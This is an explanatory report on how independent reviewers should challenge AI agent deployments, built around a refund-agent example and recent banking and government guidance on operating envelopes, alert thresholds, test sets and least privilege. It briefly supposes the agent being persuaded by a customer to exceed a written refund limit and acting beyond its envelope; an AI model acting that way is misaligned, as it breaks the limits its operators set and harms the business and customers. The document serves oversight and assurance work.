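# What an independent reviewer should challenge in an AI agent deployment

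## What is under review, and what independent review means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools such as databases, email or a command line. Organisations use agents to answer customers, make payments, write software and look for fraud. An agent's mistakes can go beyond a chatbot's bad answers to include payments and messages that have already gone out. Organisations therefore have good reason to have an agent examined by an independent reviewer, a person or body that did not build it and does not gain from its approval.

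An independent reviewer should challenge how clearly the organisation has defined the conditions it approves the agent for, how it justifies its alert thresholds, whether its test cases resemble real use, and whether it lets the agent do too much. Much of the vocabulary for this kind of review comes from banking, where US regulators have since 2011 expected independent checks on the statistical models behind credit scores and estimates of market risk.

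### How an agent works

At the centre of most agents is a large language model, a program that by itself can only generate text. Software around the model turns some of that text into actions. The agent works in a loop. It reads its instructions and the request, plans a step, calls a tool, observes the result, and repeats until the task is done or it gives up. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, divide an agent into perception, planning, memory and execution. Memory matters because whatever the agent observes feeds into its next plan, so an early misreading can affect every later step.

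For example, a retailer might use an agent to handle refunds, with tools for reading orders, issuing refunds and sending email. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the message, plans to look up the order, calls the order tool, observes that the kettle cost $45 and arrived six days ago, and proposes a refund. Before any money moves, a separate program, the risk monitor, scores how likely the proposed action is to be harmful. The refund goes through if the score is below a set level, the alert threshold. If the score is above it, a human checker approves or rejects the proposal.

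The agent handles 10,000 requests a month and proposes one action per request. About 1% of those actions are harmful, such as a refund to a fraudster or a second refund for the same order, and each costs the retailer $200 if it goes through. Without checks, the retailer would lose about $20,000 a month to about 100 harmful actions. A human check costs $4, so checking every action would cost $40,000, twice the loss it could prevent. The retailer therefore uses a monitor to pick out the few proposals worth having a person check.

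A reviewer who examines only the language model may find that it interprets the refund policy very well, but this reveals little about how often things will go wrong or how much the errors will cost. Those also depend on whether the refund tool has a $50 limit or none, whether the threshold is strict or lax, and whether checkers have three minutes or ten seconds for each case. The review therefore covers the deployment, which is one agent in one setting, with its model, instructions, tools, permissions, monitoring and staff.

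Official thinking has moved in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues find that a shared guideline is emerging across jurisdictions that risk management should focus on an agent's capabilities, autonomy and operating context, not on individual tools or the underlying model. They also cite a submission to US standards officials in which OpenAI argued that incidents may arise from the order and combination of tool calls even when no single component is at fault. For example, reading orders and sending email are each harmless alone, but together they are enough for the refund agent to send one customer's address to another. The drawback of reviewing at this level is that findings don't transfer well to other deployments. A favourable review of the retailer's deployment is weak evidence about the same model at its sister company, where the tools and staff are different.

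### Effective challenge

A reviewer needs more than independence to be useful. The best-known statement of what else is needed is in guidance that the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued on 17 April 2026. The guidance, SR 26-2 in the Federal Reserve's numbering, replaced SR 11-7 of April 2011. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis and to banks' earlier reliance on complex risk models that underestimated correlations under stress and did not get enough independent challenge.

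The remedy in both documents is "effective challenge". In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of SR 26-2, the term means critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate the risk of a model and bring about appropriate changes, from development through to monitoring. The people who do it must meet three conditions:

1. They have the expertise for a critical and objective challenge.
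2. They are independent enough to stay objective.
3. They have the standing and influence in the organisation to get changes made.

A reviewer can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third. A payments specialist on the team that built the refund agent has expertise and perhaps influence, but she would be reviewing her own work. An internal auditor who has never seen a tool configuration may be independent and senior but still miss that the refund tool has no upper limit. An outside consultant may find and report the missing limit but lack the influence to delay the launch. The guidance does not require an outsider, because the regulators hold that the quality of validation depends more on rigour and effectiveness than on the organisation chart. In practice, reviewers may not be as independent as that requires.

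A reviewer who cites the guidance should know its limits. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and its third footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks still can't ignore these systems, because under the same footnote their own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the document doesn't cover. If the retailer were a bank and its risk monitor a conventional statistical classifier, the guidance would seem to cover the monitor but not the agent it watches.

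The guidance is also not enforceable in itself. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies state that they will not criticize a bank for non-compliance, though they may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. A retailer can therefore use a definition from the guidance, but is not obliged to follow it.

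Shortly before SR 11-7 was replaced, Sharma (2026) argued in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* that the principles of this standard for statistical models remained sound, but that its tools were under strain. Those tools assume that a model stays the same between reviews, but an agent's behaviour may change. The American Banker contributor thought regulators were right to remove a framework that did not fit, and that the danger lay in putting nothing in its place. The definition of effective challenge mostly avoids this problem because its three conditions describe the reviewer and assume nothing about what is being reviewed.

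### The four questions, and a bad answer to each

*Are the conditions the agent is approved for clearly defined?* These conditions, called its operating envelope, are the stated tasks, users, inputs, actions and circumstances within which it may work. "It handles routine refunds" would be a bad answer from the retailer, because two employees could disagree about whether that covers a $900 laptop, a gift card or an order from a marketplace seller, and nobody could show that the agent had acted outside its envelope.

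*Are the alert thresholds justified?* The retailer left the monitor's threshold at 0.8 because it came set that way. That may be a good threshold, but the retailer does not know how many of the 100 harmful actions a month score below it, or how many harmless ones score above it and take up the checkers' time.

*Does the test set represent real use?* An impressive score is a bad answer if the test cases are unlike real requests. For example, an agent might get 98% of 500 test cases right, but the team wrote all 500, and each is a polite request in good English about a single order. Real customers ask about three orders at once, attach photographs and sometimes lie.

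*Is the agent allowed to do too much?* The retailer says, "We told it never to refund more than $100." But the model may fail to follow that instruction, or a customer may persuade it not to. If the payment system accepts any amount from the agent's account, the agent's action space, meaning everything it is technically able to do, includes refunds of any amount. The retailer has broken the rule of least privilege, which says that a system should get only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them.

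A bad answer to one question can spoil the answer to another. Without a definition of routine refunds, for instance, nobody can say what a representative set of them would contain.

### What official guidance already asks

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has published an addendum on agentic AI to the technical standard for Australian government agencies. Statement AGT.6 of the addendum requires continuous evaluation, and one criterion includes ensuring that agents operate within "their pre-defined constraints and access controls". That covers part of the envelope question and part of the permissions question. Agencies must also evaluate whether an agent picks the appropriate tool and passes it accurate parameters. For the refund agent, those parameters would be the right order number and the right amount.

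For testing, the statement suggests a ground-truth set, in which each case has a known right result, and scores such as precision and recall. It does not address whether the mix of cases matches real use, and it has no criterion for alert thresholds. It also recommends that agents evaluate their own output in a second stage of reasoning. This may catch slips, but it cannot replace a reviewer, because an agent checking its own output is not independent.

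The Singapore companion report comes closer to answering the third question. Under its principle of "validated deployment", Bengio and colleagues call for evaluation and release criteria that fit the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its domain and the scope of its actions. The organisation using the agent decides how much autonomy to grant and when to widen or narrow it, and third-party evaluators test the agent in environments that mirror operating conditions. The report treats least privilege as a separate principle and counts it among the clearest areas of emerging consensus, though it is not yet an enforceable regulation. However, the thresholds in validated deployment govern whether to release an agent, not the score at which a particular refund should stop and wait for a person. Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory and note that testing and deployment has fewer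 established technical practices than other stages.

US regulators left agents out in April, but the OCC (2026) announced that month that the agencies planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. On 1 May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said she expected other risk-management and governance practices to support the adoption of agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. Examiners soon began asking questions too. In June, unnamed sources in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* said a central concern was that AI systems should not exceed what they are meant to do or access. By October, the three agencies wanted to know what limits banks set on agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, and how they would shut one down, according to unnamed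 sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

On 16 September, the national body of state supervisors released an AI examination framework that covers agents. National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* (2026) explains that each state may choose whether to use it. The first federal framework, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), followed on 4 November. Its title is the federal government's new name for AI and implies nothing about how intelligent the systems are.

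National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the framework. Examiners may look at a system's authorised uses and users, its boundaries, and whether its scope has drifted. For agents, the framework points to least-privilege permissions, rate limits and kill switches. It also points to adversarial testing and independent challenge for assurance. Under the framework, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The closest the article comes to giving thresholds is the law firm's own advice to set clear triggers for human review.

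The framework is a resource for examiners and creates no new requirements, even for banks. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes the framework's language as largely permissive, with items a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Still, an examiner who asks what an agent may do and what it can reach is asking two of the four questions. The alert threshold has the least official support of the four, so a reviewer who challenges a threshold will have to argue from the deployment's own numbers.

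### Before release, after a change, after an incident

The same questions call for different evidence depending on when the reviewer asks them. Before release, the reviewer has documents, test results and the configuration, but no record of live use. Some answers are still firm, because the reviewer can check directly whether, for example, the refund tool accepts $5,000. Others, such as the share of harmful refunds that the monitor will miss, are predictions. The Federal Reserve's guidance generally places validation before first use but allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. In those cases, sound practice is to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations, and to restrict its use or watch it more closely.

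A review after a change is narrower. It covers the difference between the old deployment and the new one, and the reviewer can run the same tests on both. The difficulty is knowing that a change has happened. The retailer may raise the refund limit, rewrite the instructions or open the service to another country, and its supplier may update the model without any action by the retailer. Sharma points out that a system's behaviour can change materially without any formal redevelopment that would trigger a new validation. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports a similar point in the OCC framework, that validation at a single point in time may not be enough where model updates, prompts or third parties alter what a system does. Before release, the reviewer should therefore ask which changes will trigger a fresh review and who will notice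 them.

After an incident, the reviewer starts from a known harm and works backwards. Suppose the agent refunded one order twice. Was the request inside the envelope? Did the monitor score the second refund below the threshold, or did a checker approve it? Did the tests include a repeated claim? Why did the payment system accept two refunds for one order? To answer these questions, the reviewer needs a log of what the agent read, which tools it called, the parameters it used, and what the tools returned. This is roughly what Bengio and colleagues ask for under auditability. If the retailer kept no such log, its absence is the reviewer's first finding.

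One incident is weak evidence about how often incidents happen. The refund agent proposes about 100 harmful actions a month. If the monitor and the checkers together stop 90 of them, the other ten go through and cost $2,000, even when everything works as the retailer intended. A double refund may therefore mean that a control has broken, or it may be one of those ten. To tell which, the reviewer needs to know what rate of harm the retailer accepted when it approved the agent, and whether anyone wrote it down.

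## Four views on what the reviewer should press hardest

A reviewer with two weeks at the retailer cannot press all four questions equally hard, because each day spent reading test transcripts leaves one day less for examining the payment system's settings. Writers on agents disagree about where the time should go, and their answers fall roughly into four views. On the model-validation view, the reviewer should examine an agent with the methods banks use on quantitative models. On the bounded-operation view, the first step is to set the conditions in which the agent may work. On the least-privilege view, no one can prevent the agent from sometimes making mistakes, so the reviewer should first limit what it can do. On the live-evidence view, tests before release cannot be conclusive, so the review should rest on staged release and monitoring. Few writers hold only one of these views, and some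 appear under several headings.

### The model-validation view

*Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions*, a February 2026 white paper from the consultancy IBM Promontory, makes the boldest claim for the methods banks already use. It argues that agents do not require a new, AI-specific kind of governance, and that banks should apply their current model risk management more explicitly and continuously. The paper sets this within the "three lines of defence", in which the business that runs a system answers for it, a separate risk function challenges it, and internal audit checks both. An agent's failures are mostly operational events, such as a payment to the wrong person, which banks already have procedures for catching and repairing.

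On this view, the discipline carries over because its basic questions do not depend on the technology. *Agent Risk Management*, a blog essay whose author worked on it with the language model GPT 5.4, reduces SR 11-7, the 2011 bank guidance, to three questions: whether the approach is sound in concept, whether the outcomes support the intended use, and whether anyone monitors the system over time. Soundness covers theory, data and assumptions for a credit-scoring formula, and the essay extends it to an agent's objective, tools, permissions and memory, and the points at which a person steps in. At the retailer, a reviewer might question whether one agent should both judge a claim and pay it, even before seeing any test results.

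Such a reviewer would first ask to see the agent's decisions compared with the right ones. Before release, the retailer could run the agent on a few thousand requests that its staff have already settled. The reviewer could then look into every disagreement, since the staff will sometimes have been wrong. After release, the retailer would compare refunds with later evidence, such as an empty return parcel.

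A high score for the underlying language model is no substitute for this. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, doubt that any amount of general performance could validate one company's deployment, since the model's training did not include that company's own rules, customers and systems. They also calculate that an agent that is right 90% of the time at each step will get through four steps without error only about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the refund agent were 99% accurate at each of its four steps (reading the message, finding the order, applying the policy and filling in the refund), it would handle about 96% of requests without error and make a mistake on roughly 390 of the 10,000 a month. These figures are not forecasts, because they assume that errors at different steps are independent and that the agent never recovers from one.

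Benthall and Clark want companies to check an agent both step by step and from end to end, and they argue that the auditing principles of earlier machine learning still apply. Both work at Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, so the conclusion suits their employer. They also conclude that once a company has specified its goals well enough to validate an agent against them, a smaller and simpler model may be enough. For example, a retailer that has written its refund policy precisely enough to test may find that an ordinary program can apply most of it.

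SR 26-2 leaves agents out, as American Banker noted, which is an obvious difficulty for this view. *Agent Risk Management* takes the exclusion as support for the analogy, because each bank must now set its own standard, test against it and persuade an informed outsider that the result is reasonable. It's fair to say that this work now falls to banks, but that doesn't show that the old methods work on agents. IBM Promontory itself wants new ways to validate prompts, workflows and systems that learn during use. The claim that banks need no new discipline therefore holds better for how they assign responsibilities than for how they test agents.

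### Five assumptions that agents break

In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) examine how far the tests would have to change. They conducted a mapping study, which sorts and counts the literature on a subject, and selected 262 papers from 4,767 records. Nearly 80% of those papers date from 2025 and 2026. They argue that trust in an agent has to rest on evidence about its trajectories, the whole sequences of steps it takes, and they name five mismatches between classical software testing and agents. The right-hand column applies each mismatch to the refund agent.

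| Mismatch | What classical testing assumes | What can happen at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The same test gives the same result every time | The same message about a broken kettle leads to a refund on one run and to a request for a photograph on the next |
| Decomposition | Tests of the parts, with some tests of how they fit together, support claims about the whole | The order tool and the refund tool both work, but the agent carries the wrong order number from one to the other |
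| Specification | Testers can state the requirements exactly | The instruction is to "escalate when appropriate", and two testers disagree about whether the agent did |
| Environment | Testers can hold the operating conditions steady | Fraudsters try stories that no tester thought of |
| Temporal | Tests before release establish that the system is correct | The supplier updates the model in March, and the results from January describe a system that no longer exists |

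Mirto and colleagues say these assumptions simplify classical practice, and they still consider the older tests necessary. An ordinary unit test, which checks one component by itself, will show whether the refund tool rejects a negative amount, as it should. A model validator can adapt to some of the mismatches fairly easily by running each case many times and following it from the customer's message to the payment. But more testing will not fix a vague requirement or keep January's results valid after the model has changed.

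Research on these problems is uneven. Of the 262 papers, 105 deal mainly with behaviour, roughly whether an agent does its task acceptably, and 14 with validity over time. The search did cover validity over time, since the query for IEEE Xplore, which supplied about half of the records, included the word "drift". However, one person did the screening, and the study did not grade the papers' quality, so the counts may not reflect the value of the research on each problem. They do suggest that a reviewer will find fewer published methods for checking whether an agent's January results still hold in June than for checking how well it did in January.

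### The bounded-operation view

Someone who holds the bounded-operation view responds to a test score of 98% by asking which conditions the test cases covered. Good results on single orders from domestic customers, for example, are not evidence that the agent can handle gift cards or marketplace sellers. Until the retailer has specified the conditions, nobody can tell what its evidence covers.

The usual model is aviation, where an aircraft's approval covers stated speeds, weights and altitudes, and test flights inside those limits prove little about flight outside them. Developers of automated driving systems likewise state the roads, speeds and weather a system is meant for, and gather safety evidence for those conditions. People in both fields don't expect a machine to be safe everywhere, so they don't see a narrow approval as a failure.

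Mirto and colleagues come close to this position when they propose "bounded-autonomy contracts" to address the specification mismatch. These contracts would state the limits within which an agent may decide for itself. *Agent Risk Management* makes the operating envelope the first of its seven steps, before permissions and tests. The envelope includes the intended use, the people affected, the unacceptable outcomes, and when the agent should pause or stop. The essay treats setting the envelope as a decision for management. Engineers can stop the agent from handling orders over $300, but the retailer's managers have to decide how much error they will tolerate and which customers must always reach a person.

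At the retailer, a reviewer who takes this view might begin by asking for ten kinds of request that the agent should not handle, and for a demonstration of what happens when each one arrives. The demonstration is the harder part, but a list of exclusions does little good if the agent processes an excluded request, such as a claim on a marketplace order, like any other.

The analogy with aircraft is limited here because instruments can measure airspeed and altitude, but none can measure whether a complaint is routine. The retailer can partly address this by defining the envelope with facts that ordinary software can check, such as the price, delivery date, country and seller, but such software can't check whether the customer is telling the truth. The more of the agent's work the retailer turns into fixed rules, the closer the agent comes to what *Agent Risk Management* calls "a very expensive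 rules engine with a language interface". Mirto and colleagues list bounded-autonomy specifications in their research agenda, which suggests that the field has no settled way to write them.

### The least-privilege view

None of the five mismatches weakens a hard limit in the payment system. If the system rejects every refund above the price of the order, it does so on every run, after every model update, and however persuasive the customer is. The main argument for least privilege is that nobody can guarantee how a language model will behave, but engineers have decades of practice in restricting what an account can do. *Agent Risk Management* advises organisations to "assume that the agent will make mistakes" and to limit the possible damage to what they can withstand.

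*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is the fullest official text on the subject and guides organisations on deploying agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the 22 January launch statement from the digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. The framework has four parts: assess and bound the risks at the outset, make humans meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and enable end users to act responsibly. It puts limits on the agent first, but its other parts also support the other views.

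IMDA separates an agent's action space from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides when and how to act. Two refund agents might have the same tools, while one follows a fixed procedure and the other plans its own steps. A wider action space mostly makes errors more serious, and more autonomy makes them more likely. IMDA's list of factors that make errors more serious includes access to sensitive data, the power to change records as well as read them, and actions that are hard to reverse. It advises least privilege for both tools and data, so a coding assistant that already has up-to-date documentation may not need web search.

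IMDA defines the action space as what the agent has permission to do, not everything its tools and credentials would allow. The later version 1.5, from June 2026, seems to narrow the gap between the two. LatticeFlow's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a vendor's paraphrased summary, includes a preference for access controls over written instructions and a rule that the system denies an action when nobody is available to approve it.

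National cyber agencies share much of this concern. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The announcement warns of privilege escalation, in which a system gains more access than its owners intended. Privilege is the first of the five risk areas that TechInformed reports, followed by design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability, though the order may not be a ranking. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the guidance focuses on systems of several agents working together, so parts of it will apply only loosely to the retailer's single agent.

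A reviewer who starts from permissions can propose fixes as well as ask questions. After testing what the payment system accepts from the agent's account, she might suggest that the system refund each order only once, for no more than the price, and only to the card used for the purchase. These limits would make the double refund that the retailer feared impossible, without any improvement to the agent.

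But permissions that let an agent do its work often let it do harm too. If refunds average $45 and almost every request ends in one, the agent pays out about $15,000 a day, and a daily limit can't be much lower than that. At worst, fraudsters who found a story that worked every time could take the whole $15,000 in a day, with each refund within the limits. That is three-quarters of what harmful actions would normally cost the retailer in a month without checks. Somebody still has to judge whether the agent can tell genuine claims from false ones.

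### The live-evidence view

*How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises an October 2025 meeting at the Brookings Institution, where more than 40 experts from government, universities, civil society and industry discussed how to evaluate agents. It concludes that benchmarks cannot replace assessment in real conditions, because agents work through long interactions with people and systems that a contained test does not reproduce. It recommends controlled pilots, adversarial testing and monitored trials with real users, then continued monitoring, since an agent's behaviour may change as its users, surroundings and objectives change. It compares the field to the Wright brothers' stage of flight, with impressive demonstrations but too little reliability for sustained use. Models have improved considerably since the meeting, but the argument against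 relying on benchmarks does not depend on how good the models are. However, the paper reports expert opinion from a workshop and includes no experiment comparing benchmarks with assessment in real conditions.

IMDA reaches a similar position out of caution. Because organisations cannot test every outcome in advance, it recommends releasing agents gradually, starting with experienced users, safer tools or lower-risk systems. *Agent Risk Management* describes the change of attitude as a move from certification, which means judging whether a system is safe enough to approve, to convergence, which means judging whether the organisation can keep pulling it back into acceptable bounds. Its list of what an independent reviewer should challenge contains the four questions and five more, most of which concern events after release: whether monitoring covers actual harms, whether staff classify incidents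 correctly, whether repairs come in time, whether anyone understands the vendor's changes, and whether the combined risk is visible. Someone who holds the live-evidence view could fairly object that a reviewer who asks only the first four questions stops too early.

Such a reviewer would ask the retailer how many requests the agent will handle in its first month, which results would make the retailer stop it, and who has the authority to do so. The essay calls a dashboard that leads to no decision "theatre".

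Suppose the retailer starts with a pilot on 5% of its traffic, or 500 requests a month, and expects about five harmful proposals. Having a person check every proposal would cost $2,000, which is more than the $1,000 those five would cost if they all went through, but the retailer would learn the right answer in every case. It would learn much less about rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 2,000 requests would appear about five times a month at full volume, but the chance of seeing it among 500 requests is about 22%. A clean first month is therefore weak evidence about uncommon faults, and a longer pilot costs more and delays the benefits.

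Live trials also raise a fairness problem, because real customers bear the mistakes. That may be tolerable when the mistake is a late refund on a kettle, but if the agent can close accounts or send personal data to strangers, the organisation would need strong evidence before exposing any customers to it. The live-evidence view is strongest where errors are small, visible and reversible.

### Where the views meet and where they part

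The four views are largely compatible. A retailer can cap refunds, write down which orders the agent may handle, test it on old requests, and then release it to a small share of customers. The retailer also can't apply least privilege until it has stated the task. A pilot is easier to justify when a cap limits the damage, and the pilot's results give the validator outcomes to compare.

The views conflict when one of the pieces is missing. If the retailer has excellent results from six months of use but the refund tool has no upper limit, a model validator might approve the deployment and recommend adding one, while a reviewer who favors least privilege would stop it until the limit was in place. If the limits are tight but there are almost no test results, the least-privilege reviewer might well approve the deployment and recommend more testing, while the validator would stop it until the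 results were in.

Their first disagreement in principle is over whether anyone can state an envelope in advance. Holders of the bounded-operation view think the retailer must state one, because otherwise it has nothing definite to approve. Holders of the live-evidence view expect customers to make requests that nobody foresaw, and *Agent Risk Management*, which calls for an envelope, also acknowledges that the first design will be wrong in important ways. A narrow first envelope with a revision date would satisfy most people on both sides, but not a retailer that bought the agent to handle unusual requests.

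The four views divide differently over the monitor's threshold. A validator would justify it by how many harmful actions the monitor misses and how many harmless ones it stops. On the bounded-operation view, the threshold has to follow from the losses that management has agreed to accept, and on the live-evidence view, any threshold is provisional until real cases come in. Someone who relies on permissions would want the threshold to matter less, because a cap has already reduced the possible loss from a miss. IMDA calls for predefined alert thresholds, with examples including attempted unauthorised access and too many repeated tool calls in a given time, but it offers no method for choosing the number. It also lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. Following that advice for every refund would cost the retailer twice what it could save, so the retailer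 still has to decide which payments to check.

A reviewer can question whether any test set can represent real use. IMDA advises organisations to choose representative data, copy live conditions as closely as they safely can, and repeat tests so that rare behaviour is more likely to appear. *Agent Risk Management* doubts that this is often possible, because a representative environment may be too difficult to build. Tabassi and colleagues consider current simulations poor proxies for the real world, largely because human behaviour is hard to model. The retailer has an advantage over most organisations because it has years of real requests on file. However, people wrote those requests to human staff, and fraudsters may change their approach once they know that a machine is reading.

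Under the least-privilege view, the strictest on breadth, any permission the task does not need is too broad. But people can disagree about what a task needs. Access to a customer's full order history would help the agent notice someone who claims a refund every month, but it would also expose years of purchases if the agent leaked them. IBM Promontory would sort agents into tiers by their autonomy and impact, with heavier controls on the higher tiers, so an agent with broad permissions could pass if it received enough scrutiny. On the live-evidence view, the retailer should start with narrow permissions and expand them as the agent's record justifies it.

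The last disagreement is about who is qualified to judge the agent. In the model-validation view, it should be a risk specialist outside the team that built it. Permissions need review by a security engineer, and the envelope needs review by people who know the refund policy and the customers. Benthall and Clark give the deciding role to the organisation that relies on the agent, because the model's supplier can offer only general assurances. Sharma, who manages model risk at Citigroup, reports that firms are reconsidering who should be responsible for validation, and whether real-time monitoring and built-in controls might work better than a single check before release. Tabassi and colleagues see a need for outside evaluators but doubt that grants alone will sustain them. IBM Promontory notes that risk departments have begun to use agents in their own work, so the people who challenge the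 refund agent may be relying on a similar system to do it.

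## Whether the operating envelope is clearly defined

The bounded-operation view is modeled on aviation and automated driving, where designers also plan for what happens at a limit. On many modern airliners, software blocks control inputs that would take the aircraft outside its safe limits, known as the flight envelope. The equivalent for an automated car is its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in. When those conditions end, the car must either hand control back to the driver or bring itself to a safe stop, depending on its level of automation.

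The retailer's "It handles routine refunds" offers neither a measurable limit nor a plan for what to do on reaching one.

### A formal definition

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an agent's operating envelope as a set of five parts:

- Permitted actions (Π): what the agent may do.
- Domain scope (Σ): the subjects it may reason about.
- Safety properties (Φ): statements that must stay true throughout every run.
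- Governance rules (Γ): laws and regulations that limit its decisions.
- Autonomy level (Λ): how far it may act without a person.

The worked example is an agent that looks for money laundering. It may flag a suspicious transaction, file reports with the authorities and escalate a case, but it may not approve a loan. One of its safety properties is that it never tells a customer about a suspicious-activity report on them.

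The autonomy level runs from L0 to L3. At L0 the agent only makes suggestions, and a person approves every action. At L1 it draws up a plan for a person to approve. At L2 it acts on its own within its boundaries and escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold. At L3 it acts on its own throughout and reports afterwards. Tuan and Sanyal want each higher level to require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark.

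They also define what it means for a run to stay inside the envelope. They describe a run as a chain of situations and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on). The run complies only if every step i meets four conditions:

1. The action aᵢ is in Π.
2. The subject matter of the situation sᵢ lies within Σ.
3. Every safety property in Φ is true of sᵢ.
4. Every governance rule in Γ allows aᵢ in sᵢ.

One bad step puts the whole run outside the operating envelope. If a refund agent refunds the right kettle at the right price but then emails the receipt to another customer, the whole run fails.

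These conditions do not include the autonomy level, so an agent approved only for L0 could pay refunds without asking anyone and still meet all four, unless a governance rule also requires a person to approve them. The conditions also apply to only one step at a time. A second refund for the same kettle is a permitted action on a permitted subject, so the check will catch it only if the situation it examines includes the order's refund history. For rules that span several steps, Tuan and Sanyal use temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually happen. In their example, whenever a transaction exceeds $10,000, the agent must eventually file a report.

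Tuan founded the company that develops the platform in the paper. The paper's experiment is about generating test scenarios, so it does not show that a formal envelope makes agents safer. No agent in the pilot reached the proposed 95% pass rate for outright approval, a figure the authors call illustrative. A reviewer can still use the five parts as a list of what the organisation should have written down.

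### A full envelope for the refund agent

The five parts do not obviously cover the agent's users or the form of their input. Tuan and Sanyal describe a case that suggests this matters. At a Vietnamese bank, an agent that screened new customers missed two matches against a UN sanctions list because a faulty rule had removed the accents from Vietnamese names.

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) fills much of this gap. It is a framework for validating agents in drug development, written by a team mostly from AstraZeneca, NVIDIA and the research company IQVIA, and based on 113 sources and interviews with 18 specialists. It begins with a statement of the "context of use", which covers the intended users, workflow, objectives, permitted data sources and adjacent systems. The statement also covers the decisions the agent influences, the actions it must not take, the points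 at which it escalates, and the organisation's assumptions about human oversight.

The envelope below combines the two approaches for the refund agent.

| Part | What the retailer writes | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Settle claims that an item arrived broken, or did not work when the customer first used it | A person who reads the message |
| Users | Customers who have logged in and are writing about their own order | Software |
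| Inputs | A message in English about one order, with or without photographs | Software, with some errors |
| Domain scope | Refunds on orders that the retailer itself sold for $300 or less and delivered in its home country in the past 30 days | Software |
| Permitted actions | Read that order, propose one refund to the original card, email that customer, pass the case to a person | Software |
| Prohibited actions | Change an address or a price, issue a gift card, promise compensation | Software, except for promises |
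| Safety properties | No order gets two refunds, no refund exceeds the price paid, and no customer receives another customer's data | Software for the refunds, and partly for the data |
| Governance rules | Consumer law, and the refund policy by version number | A lawyer or policy specialist |
| Autonomy level | L2: a refund goes through if it scores below the alert threshold, and otherwise waits for a person | Software |
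| Edge | Outside any clause above, pay nothing, tell the customer that a person will reply, and pass on the case with the reason | A demonstration |
| End of approval | A new model, tool, data source, refund limit or group of customers, or 12 months after approval | Logs, and a named manager |

The task clause is about what the customer claims, not what happened to the kettle. If the retailer wrote "genuine claims only", every successful fraud would fall outside the envelope, but the wording would not help anyone spot fraud. The monitor and the human checkers must judge whether a claim is true.

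The autonomy clause also differs slightly from Tuan and Sanyal's L2, in which the agent escalates when its own confidence is low. An agent that has misread a message may still be very confident, so the retailer relies on a separate monitor.

The case for writing all this down still rests on argument rather than measurement. Neither Tuan and Sanyal nor Burugupalli and colleagues compare the harm done by agents with clear operating envelopes and agents with vague ones.

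### Testing the wording

A clause is clear if people who did not write it apply it the same way. To test this, the reviewer can pick 50 requests, mostly awkward ones, and give them to two staff members who had no part in drafting the envelope. Each independently sorts the requests into those inside the envelope and those outside it.

Suppose the clause is "The agent handles routine refunds for damaged goods." Both readers put the same 30 requests inside the envelope and the same 10 outside, and they disagree on the other 10, so they agree on 80% of the cases. One reader puts 72% of the cases inside and the other 68%, and at those rates they would agree on about 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. Here it is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

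The disputed cases are more useful than the score. In seven of them, the item had worked for a week or two and then failed, which one reader called damage and the other called a warranty claim. In the other three, only the box was dented. The retailer can rewrite the clause to cover both situations: "The agent handles claims that an item arrived broken, or did not work when the customer first used it. Later faults and damaged packaging go to a person." If two new readers then disagree on only two of the 50 cases, kappa rises to about 0.92.

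This shows that the wording has improved on hard cases, but not how often readers would disagree in normal use. To estimate that, the reviewer would need a random sample of requests, and 50 would be a small one. Even if the readers agreed on all 50, they might still disagree on almost 6% of requests (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or nearly 600 a month. Burugupalli and colleagues likewise acknowledge that nobody has yet established whether different assessors using their framework would reach the same result.

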